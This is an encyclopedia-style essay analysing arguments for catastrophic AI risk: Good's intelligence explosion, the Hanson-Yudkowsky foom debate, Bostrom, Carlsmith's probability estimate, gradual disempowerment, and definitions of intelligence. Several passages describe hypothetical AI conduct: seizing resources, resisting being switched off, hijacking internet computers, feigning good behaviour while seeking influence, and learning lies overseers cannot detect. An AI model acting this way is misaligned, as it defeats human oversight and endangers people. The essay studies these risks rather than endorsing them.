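# How far intuitions about intelligence support arguments for AI risk

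## The argument from intelligence and the debate over sudden takeoff

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic begin with claims about intelligence in general and only later deal with particular machines. Their premises are that intelligence is a broad ability, that machines can have much more of it than people, that such machines can build even more intelligent ones, and that great intelligence brings great power. The conclusion is that people may be unable to stop the resulting machines if those machines have goals people would reject. Writers have disputed this argument since the 1960s, and much of the dispute is about its premises, which its first proponents could not test.

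### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of the argument. Good, a statistician who had given talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

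Part of Good's argument follows from his definition. If people designed the machine, and it is far better than any person at design, it can presumably improve on their work, so long as a better design exists. The explosion doesn't follow, because it requires each generation of machines to make the next improvement come faster, and we can't infer from a definition of the first machine how hard later improvements will be. Good also compared the machine with individual people, but producing a computer takes many people working together. Instead of addressing these gaps, he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. An article on Gizmodo nevertheless called the passage "a simple and elegant proof".

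Good hedged more elsewhere in the paper. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He called the whole work speculative and made no apology for it, because he thought any endeavour needs the most speculation at its start. He was not pessimistic, though. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the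 economist J. M. Keynes, but added that this value could be positive or negative.

### Six premises

Good and his successors combined several claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. The *generality premise* is that intelligence is largely one broad ability that carries over between tasks, so the colleague who learns the accounts quickest is often also the quickest to learn the new software. The *headroom premise* is that abilities far above those of the best humans are possible, and that machines will reach them soon after reaching the human level. In arithmetic, for example, a pocket calculator is already faster than any bookkeeper. The *compounding premise* is that gains in AI ability speed up further gains enough to outweigh diminishing returns, much as savings grow faster when the saver leaves the interest in the account.

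The remaining premises concern what happens to everyone else. The *locality premise* is that one project or system can get far ahead of all others. The *power premise* is that much greater intelligence brings much greater power over the world. For example, people keep lions in zoos, though a lion would win a fight with its keeper. The *goals premise* is that high intelligence does not by itself bring goals that humans would approve of, just as a skilled locksmith can either let a family back into their house or rob it.

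Good's passage rests mostly on the ideas that machines could far surpass human intelligence and that they could then design still better machines. He touched on goals only in his condition that the machine be docile. He did not discuss there whether one machine would get ahead of all the others, a question that later became central to the argument.

### Recursive self-improvement, explosion and takeoff

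Much of the later vocabulary comes from a long dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, happens when AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. Authors differ on whether the term still applies when humans take part. Yudkowsky used it narrowly, for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, and objected when people stretched it to cover humanity inventing farming. In his example, an AI is asked to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories by the old method, it can install the new one in its own code, and the improved system then takes up the next problem. A human scientist who discovers something about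 memory cannot rewrite their own brain to use it.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress speed up without further outside help. Some authors reserve the term for growth to infinity in finite time. Others use it more loosely. Yudkowsky, for example, allowed that humans with brain-computer interfaces might set one off, with each generation designing the next. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a takeoff that is both fast and local, in which one AI project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or hours.

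### Four ways of holding one claim

An abstract intuition is a general claim that someone accepts because it seems right on reflection, before anyone has derived it from a tested theory or measured it. To derive a claim is to reach it from stated assumptions by steps that others can check. To extrapolate is to continue a recorded pattern past the end of the record, and to measure is to observe the quantity itself. People can accept the same claim on any of these grounds. An example is the compounding premise that progress in AI will speed up once AI does the research.

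Yudkowsky first held this view as an intuition. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, he had once asked, what happens when computers are doing the research? By 2008 the question sounded "horrifyingly naive" to him, because progress does not work so simply, but he still believed that the future contains a feedback loop that the past did not. He was very sure of this, and wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if minds running a million times faster than human engineers took over the engineers' work and technology then advanced more slowly than before. He had no data on such minds and did not quantify his prediction.

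Yudkowsky used two equations to illustrate what recursion does, and a bond that pays $10 a year shows the difference between them. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, *y = m·t*. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of growth depends on the amount already there, *dy/dt = m·y*, and exponential growth strictly follows. But if each gain makes the next one harder to get, as in *dy/dt = m/y*, the total grows only with the square root of time. Mathematics cannot show which assumption about returns fits AI research, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get a description of a self-improving AI by solving such equations.

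Hanson reached a related conclusion by extrapolation. He saw the long past as steady growth with rare jumps to a faster rate, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extending this pattern, he expected another jump within about a century, after which the world economy would double every week to month. Because the forecast doesn't depend on a theory of minds, it gives little reason to name AI as the cause, and Hanson said he made it without regard to which innovation came next. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

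A measurement would compare how fast a laboratory improves its AI systems with and without those systems' help. Nobody could make this comparison in 2008 because no AI system could do AI research.

### The foom debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and did most of their arguing there in November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 29 June 2011 they debated in person at the financial firm Jane Street Capital. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts in 2013 with a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson wrote a further post in 2014, according to LessWrong, the online forum to which Yudkowsky had moved his own writing.

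Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its managers have picked a set of tools that help improve one another, and they plan to keep the main improvements to themselves until they can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. A few days later he asked why the same plan should be any more believable coming from a small team of AI minds.

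Yudkowsky stated the claim most fully on 1 December, when he wrote that a "fast, local increase in capability" was likely at some point in the development of AI. By fast he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", but ten days later he added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. At Jane Street he described the scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". He imagined a small team that finds some deep insights, combines them with published work and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement then helps the AI find the next.

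The AI might also improve faster by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. Its processors would run at about two billion cycles a second, compared with some two hundred for the brain, and a mind that did human-style thinking a million times faster would experience a subjective year in thirty-one seconds. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would then depend entirely on the AI's goals, which he expected to be bad unless its builders had taken extraordinary care. He warned that an AI trained to value happiness by being shown pictures of smiling people might turn the galaxy into tiny smiling faces.

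Hanson doubted the "local" part above all. Citing the economic literature, he argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most of these come from other people's work. Firms copy one another, employees take secrets to new jobs, and shared standards let everyone use the same parts. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. He expected AI to develop the same way, with many teams making small advances and building on one another's work. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead.

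This stemmed from a disagreement about what makes a mind good. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small, separable pieces it has accumulated. He thought content mattered far more. He said New York is full of design flaws, yet a developer who laid out a better-planned city in the desert would attract few residents, because New York's value comes from the number of people there doing particular things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

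Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed on how much improvement the scenario required. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. He guessed that going from unimportant to ruling the world would take more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Yudkowsky thought that figure was wrong for a single week. He allowed some years to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he read Yudkowsky as giving it more than 10 percent.

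Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much else. According to a list Hanson drew up at the start, both accepted that machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. Hanson went further at Jane Street, where he granted that Yudkowsky might be right and said he was glad somebody was working on the possibility. When asked, he had no doubt that a person could take over the present world with a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future, and so he conceded much of the headroom and power premises.

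Hanson even described a path to a sudden lead that he found credible. In whole-brain emulation, engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. Hanson pointed out that an emulation does nothing useful until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. The first team to succeed could therefore make a great many workers at once if computing were cheap at the time, though he thought that timing relatively unlikely. He did not expect AI to arrive gently, and in the main exchange he called locality "the real sticking point".

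The audience at the Jane Street debate voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Before the debate, 45 people voted for the proposition and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against, so 20 fewer people took a side. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific, and Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

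Neither man persuaded the other, and both described their disagreement as a clash of intuitions. Yudkowsky said at Jane Street that AI probably still needed about ten big insights, and certainly more than one and fewer than a thousand. He had reached the number by reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science and a textbook on probabilistic reasoning and asking himself how much was missing, and he conceded that this was among his "more intuitive, less easily quantified" arguments. Hanson had looked at AI research and seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts". He asked for evidence of a rapid series of powerful insights, framed in concepts that had already proved useful on other problems. Yudkowsky replied that nothing on record resembles a self-improving AI closely enough to provide such evidence.

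Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people who know each other's opinions should not be able to go on disagreeing, and Yudkowsky told the audience that their failure to converge was "really quite embarrassing". They had traded examples from evolution, economics, chip design and city planning, and each found the other's examples beside the point. Neither could settle what would count as evidence for such general claims by offering another example.

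## Which risk arguments depend on which claims

Only some of the main arguments for AI catastrophe require an intelligence explosion or a single dominant project. We can find out which of the six premises an argument depends on by removing them one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

### Five arguments for catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest version of the classic argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument centres on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Bostrom argued that if AI passes quickly from roughly human level to far above it, the first project to get there could gain such a lead before its rivals caught up. Two further claims make the lead dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit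 on what its final goal could be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as acquiring money or staying switched on. For example, an AI that wants only to maximise a factory's output of paperclips has reason to seize other people's wealth and stop them from turning it off.

This argument uses all six premises. If the locality premise is false, no project gets a decisive lead, and rivals might be able to stop a dangerous AI. The compounding premise is easier to replace, because a sudden lead can have other causes. Bostrom described a "hardware overhang", in which so much computing power already exists that a new kind of program can run very fast or in many copies as soon as someone writes it. The brain emulations that Hanson discussed could give their makers a similar head start.

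In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reads the book as Good's and Bostrom's reasoning restated as a certainty, and objects that nobody has yet observed sustained recursive self-improvement. This objection bears mainly on how soon a superintelligence might be built, because the book's claim is about what happens if one is built, and steady progress could produce one without an intelligence explosion. The claim doesn't need locality either, since several superintelligences would be no safer than one if all of them had bad goals. It does need strong forms of the power and goals premises. El Louadi also questions the goals premise, noting that current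 models flatter their users and that standard techniques have reduced serious failures. That is some evidence about the models of 2025, but Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about much more capable ones.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The systems he considered need only outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They must also be able to make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith did not assume any of the dramatic takeoffs he listed, which include an intelligence explosion and one that leaves a single group far ahead. He argued that many AI systems could together disempower humanity, just as humans collectively have power over chimpanzees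 even though no single person rules the world.

Carlsmith's argument depends on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad (2026) challenged in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money or influence would plausibly help with most goals, but the argument requires the much stronger claim that AI agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad argued that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes this stronger claim.

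Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two slower failures in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, people use AI to pursue what they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, and gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they wanted, such as actual safety. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as this helps them gain influence, until a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off many failures at once. Neither failure requires a sudden jump in ability or a dominant project, but both depend on the goals premise because they start from AI systems that pursue something other than what people want.

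Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, dropped even that requirement. They argued that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. Wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy, and workers spend them on things that other workers produce. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and money stops flowing mainly to workers. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits then has little reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner intended.

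This argument depends on AI being general. If AI replaced people in only some kinds of thinking, they could move to other work, as they did when calculators took over arithmetic. The argument also needs a claim outside the six premises, that people will fail to stop the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objected that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political resistance and social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expected companies to use their growing wealth to influence the governments and the culture that might otherwise restrain them. A theory of intelligence gives little help in judging that prediction, because it is about politics.

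The table shows which premises each argument depends on. "Weaker" means a milder version of the premise is enough, for example that AI beats people at some important tasks rather than nearly all.

| Argument | Generality | Headroom | Compounding | Locality | Power | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If anyone builds it | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
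| Power-seeking AI | Weaker | Weaker | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slower failures | Weaker | Weaker | No | No | Weaker | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Weaker | No | No | Weaker | No |

Disproving foom would therefore refute only one of these five arguments. The arguments that involve slower change, however, must explain why people would fail to correct the problem over years or decades.

### Carlsmith's estimate

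Carlsmith divided his argument into six steps and gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had come true. Multiplying these probabilities gives his estimate of the chance that all six happen by 2070.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
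| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

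Step 5 relies heavily on intuition about the power premise. There are no records of how often AI failures that do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, lead to a permanent loss of control. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, and Carlsmith published a table of them. For step 5, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 95 percent and Thorstad gave 0.5 percent. If we replace only Carlsmith's figure for step 5 and keep his other five, the result is 12.2 percent with Kokotajlo's figure and 0.06 percent with Thorstad's, a 190-fold difference.

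The reviewers' overall estimates were even further apart, ranging from 0.00002 percent (Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Soares). When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own steps, he got results from about 1 to 40 percent. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. The calculation is still useful for finding where people disagree, but its 5 percent result is one person's judgement.

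### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objects to this way of estimating, and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example behind the name. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent. Silver may have been right to start with a low number, but he probably went wrong in the later stages, where he should have imagined that Trump had already passed the first four.

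People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 50 percent each give a combined probability of 1.6 percent, while six at 90 percent give 53 percent. A list may also treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid the method altogether.

The usual reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, so the fault lies in the numbers people put in. Carlsmith, who knew of the objection, answered that a direct guess at the final probability can hide the same steps, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. He also accepted that his estimate was a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe by routes that skip a step, and said he would add a percentage point or two for them. As a check, he rewrote the argument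 in three steps and again got about 5 percent, but this is weak evidence because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. The correction can be much larger. Kokotajlo's six steps multiply to about 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that listing many routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. If there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a true chance of 1 percent, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent. Someone who guesses 5 percent for each route will get 40 percent. Soares would have preferred to start from survival and ask how many things must go right, which makes catastrophe the default. The choice of what to list can therefore affect the estimate as much as the evidence does.

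### Garfinkel's criticism

Splitting an argument into steps doesn't help much if the words in the steps are vague. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic arguments in a 2020 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He supported work on AI safety, and *Superintelligence* had first drawn him to the subject. But he thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny, given how much money and how many careers people had committed because of them.

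Part of his complaint was that the arguments rely on loose concepts such as general intelligence and goals, and illustrate them with deliberately silly thought experiments like the paperclip factory. The phrase "as smart as a person", for example, suggests a single system that acquires every human ability at about the same time. If abilities arrive one by one over many years, it is unclear when the phrase applies, and people will have experience with many weaker systems by then. The orthogonality thesis has a similar gap because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while the risk depends on which ones engineers are likely to produce. The same training shapes both a system's abilities and its goals, so the two may be linked in practice.

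Some defenders replied that the classic arguments were overextended rather than wrong. They held that the theses about goals and rapid progress identified real possibilities, and that later writers added the premises needed to apply them to actual AI systems. Carlsmith disagreed that the case for concern had drifted over the years. He thought its core had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and might have reason to disempower humans if their objectives were bad. He also named the tasks at which a system must excel, so that he didn't have to rely on the word "intelligence".

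This answers much of the complaint about intelligence, though Carlsmith conceded that his premises were too imprecise for a real forecasting contest. Garfinkel had another reason to concentrate on the older arguments, which was that the newer ones often existed only as a few blog posts or a single paper. Critics had therefore tested the newer arguments less, even if those arguments had fewer doubtful premises.

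### Steady progress and the value of time

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion that people on both sides were paying too much attention to the intelligence explosion. He wrote that AI had gone from failing at simple addition to solving mathematical problems nobody had been able to solve in about three years, and nobody called that an explosion. If progress continued at the same steady rate, he expected AI to become superhuman in most fields within relatively few years. If he is right, the headroom premise no longer depends on the compounding premise.

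Smith also thought that slowing AI down would do little to prevent an explosion. If progress has to reach some threshold to set one off, halving its speed might move the date from 2032 to 2037. Only halting progress completely would prevent an explosion, and he did not believe that governments could do that. Alignment research would fall behind as soon as an explosion began.

The last part of Smith's argument counts against his conclusion. He granted that slowing down might work if progress stays steady, because alignment research could then catch up. So the case for slowing down depends heavily on whether to expect an explosion. He also gave little value to the extra years before the threshold, but their value depends on how long researchers need to learn how to control such systems. Five years would be very valuable if they needed four, but not if they needed fifty.

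The speed of AI progress affects how well people can correct problems. Carlsmith expected weaker AI systems to give "warning shots", such as lying to their users or trying to escape from a test environment. If much stronger systems follow within weeks, researchers have little time to find the cause and governments have little time to act. Over a decade, companies could recall products and governments could pass laws or agree on treaties, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. Faster progress also makes a given head start a larger advantage. A project three months ahead of its rival is about 19 percent more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

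More time does not guarantee a good result. Carlsmith pointed out that developers who punish an AI for lying may only teach it to tell lies they can't detect. He added that more capable systems will be better at hiding, so warnings may become rarer while the danger grows. He compared the problem with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the danger by the 1980s, yet emissions continued.

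The risk therefore depends on how fast AI improves compared with people's ability to control it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call the difference between AI's capabilities and people's ability to control them the capability–control gap. Steady progress can widen the gap if oversight improves more slowly, although nobody has a common scale for measuring both. They add that a widening gap can still be safe if there was enough margin to begin with.

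Extra time probably helps least against gradual disempowerment, because people could have decades to respond and still see no single failure that made them act. If an AI steals money or breaks into a computer, people have a definite event to respond to. But Kulveit and colleagues described a decline in which people lose influence over the economy while it keeps growing and may even make them richer.

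## Conceptual analysis: what "intelligence" means in these arguments

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine only by comparing it with people, so his definition gives no way of measuring how far ahead of them a machine is. Later writers tried to define intelligence as a quantity that a person, an animal or a program could have more or less of. Much of the writing on AI risk draws on two of these definitions, one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and one by Yudkowsky.

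### Universal intelligence

After surveying many earlier definitions, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a formula. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it interacts with, which also gives it a numerical reward for how well it is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

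The formula adds up the agent's performance over every environment in a very large set:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros, for example, has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter based this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

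Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.113, while an agent with the opposite results scores about 0.013. Because simple environments carry so much more weight, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

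The formula doesn't account for the time or energy an agent uses, because Legg and Hutter put no limits on its internal workings. A program that needs a power station and a thousand years for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly on a phone. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

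The choice of environments is a bigger problem. The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching machines changes the complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for reasonable machines. But a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless we restrict which machines are allowed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

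AI risk depends on how well an AI performs in the one world where people live. An AI could score high by solving many simple puzzles and still be bad at running a company, and one that scored as low as Deep Blue could be excellent at designing viruses. Writers on risk can avoid this problem by using only the verbal definition, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) did in discussing the intelligence explosion, but that definition doesn't provide a numerical score.

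### Optimization power

Yudkowsky proposed a different measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from October 2008, shortly before the foom debate. It starts with the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one the agent achieved. This fraction is the chance that a random choice would have done at least as well. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by this fraction, so a smaller fraction means more optimization power.

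Suppose a driver can choose among 1,024 routes and prefers shorter ones. If she takes the shortest, the chance that a random choice would do as well is 1 in 1,024. Since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, she has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If she takes the fourth shortest, four routes are at least as good, so the chance is 1 in 256 and the score is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the chance that a random choice would do as well.

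The score does not depend on how the driver found the route. She gets 10 bits whether she saw the answer at once or spent a month driving all 1,024 routes. One reader complained that the measure ignores the number of trials. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a later online discussion, someone replied that the measure already includes resources such as computing time and memory. That is true only if the outcomes we rank include the resources used, so that "shortest route, found after a month" counts as a worse outcome than "shortest route, found at once".

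Speed has the same problem. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's piece, asked whether the measure should be in bits per second. He then pointed out that this would make it proportional to a computer's clock speed, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent. The score also depends on which outcomes are listed. If we add 1,024 absurd routes via the coast, the driver's score rises to 11 bits even though she has done nothing differently.

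Hanson asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition again includes both resource use and breadth, but the post contains no formula for either. He also accepted that we can't calculate exact optimization power for most real problems.

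Hanson's question matters for the power premise. If "more intelligent" means "better at getting what it wants", then greater intelligence brings greater power by definition. But then anyone who predicts that AI will soon be far more intelligent than people is also predicting that it will get what it wants in the world, and high marks in mathematics aren't enough evidence for that.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

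Hanson argued against treating intelligence as a single quantity in his June 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion". He wrote that people want better tea, cars and planets, but nobody expects to find one mechanism behind all betterness and improve everything by improving it. He suspected that talk of an intelligence explosion made that mistake about intelligence, treating a word for doing well at many mental tasks as the name of a single thing that causes the success.

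The comparison shows that things described by the same word need not share a cause, but intelligence may still have one, because some broad words do refer to a single property. People called both soup and iron hot long before physicists found that temperature was the same quantity in both. Some of Hanson's critics argue that the specialised parts of the human brain develop through one general learning system. If so, improving that system could improve many abilities at once.

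In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson gave a more general reason for doubt. A few of our best theories are very general, but most apply only in particular contexts, and together they still leave much that we can't predict. He expected new theories to reduce this remaining detail but not eliminate it. Readers have applied this to intelligence, arguing that if a mind works well because of thousands of particular facts and tricks, no single insight will make it much better at everything, and progress will come from many mostly independent advances. This supports Hanson's view in the foom debate that a mind's content matters more than its architecture. It weakens arguments that don't need a sudden jump less, since an AI could also accumulate a great many details.

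Critics of general intelligence also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s. Roughly, these show that no method of search or prediction beats any other when we average over all possible problems. For example, a program might see the digits 1, 1 and have to predict whether the next will be 1 or 0. If every sequence is equally likely, half of those that begin 1, 1 continue with 1 and half with 0, so any rule the program uses will be right half the time, no matter how many digits it sees first.

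The proof is correct, but it gives patternless worlds as much weight as orderly ones. In our world, bread that fed people yesterday usually feeds them today, and learners who expect such patterns to continue do much better than those who expect the opposite. Yudkowsky accepted that thinking would be useless in a completely disordered universe. The generality premise requires only an ability that works across many problems in our universe, and the theorems do not rule that out or limit it to just above the human level. But they show that every successful learner relies on some assumption about its world. Legg and Hutter assume that simple environments deserve more weight, and Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of their measure that uses simpler, finite machines.

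The AI researcher François Chollet took this dependence further in a 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body, environment and culture, and doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive for long on the sea floor. On this view, improving the brain alone will soon bring little benefit, because the body, environment and culture become the limit. This is a serious objection to the scenario of a brain in a box in a basement. It has less force against an AI that companies have trained on human writing and connected to banks, laboratories and factories, because such a system already has access to much of the human environment. People have to study actual systems to find out how much their surroundings limit them.

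In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most detailed case against a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's verbal definition. But there are very many goals and environments, and they see no principled way to sort them into types and decide how much each type should count. One model of intelligence might give a system a level of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give it a very different level. They note that an exponential curve of intelligence needs a vertical axis, and that without one, whatever is growing exponentially can't be intelligence.

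Whether an AI counts as more intelligent than a person can depend on how their skills are weighted. Suppose an AI scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in handling people, while a manager scores 50 and 60. If both skills count equally, the AI averages 60 and the manager 55. If handling people counts three times as much as mathematics, the AI averages 45 and the manager 57.5. The weights matter less if the skills usually rise and fall together, and researchers can test statistically whether they do in AI systems.

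Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be very capable, just as people are despite falling for optical illusions. They also warn against inferring broad ability from an AI's high score on an IQ test. They doubt that AI will outperform people in virtually all intellectual tasks, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

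### Danger without a single number

A broad ability can be dangerous even if nobody can put a number on it. Military strength is an example. There is no natural way to add up tanks, ships, morale and supply lines, and experts disagree about which of two similar armies is stronger, but a small country next to a much larger one still has good reason to worry. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea of an intelligence explosion on similar grounds in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), arguing that intelligence need only exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist".

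Comparisons are also easier when one side is ahead in every skill. If the AI in the example scored 90 in both skills, it would be ahead of the manager however the skills were weighted. So Bostrom could define superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains without a single scale of intelligence. An AI with less even abilities could still be dangerous if it was good at hacking and persuasion and bad at folding laundry.

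This reply works better for the power premise than for the compounding premise. To say that each improvement speeds up the next, we need to say what is improving and by how much. A fuzzy concept is too imprecise for that, though a narrower quantity might work, such as how much computing power an AI needs to reach a given test score. But a fall in that quantity shows only that AI has become more efficient at those tests, and someone has to show separately that the other abilities improve along with it.

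### The orthogonality thesis and the charge of equivocation

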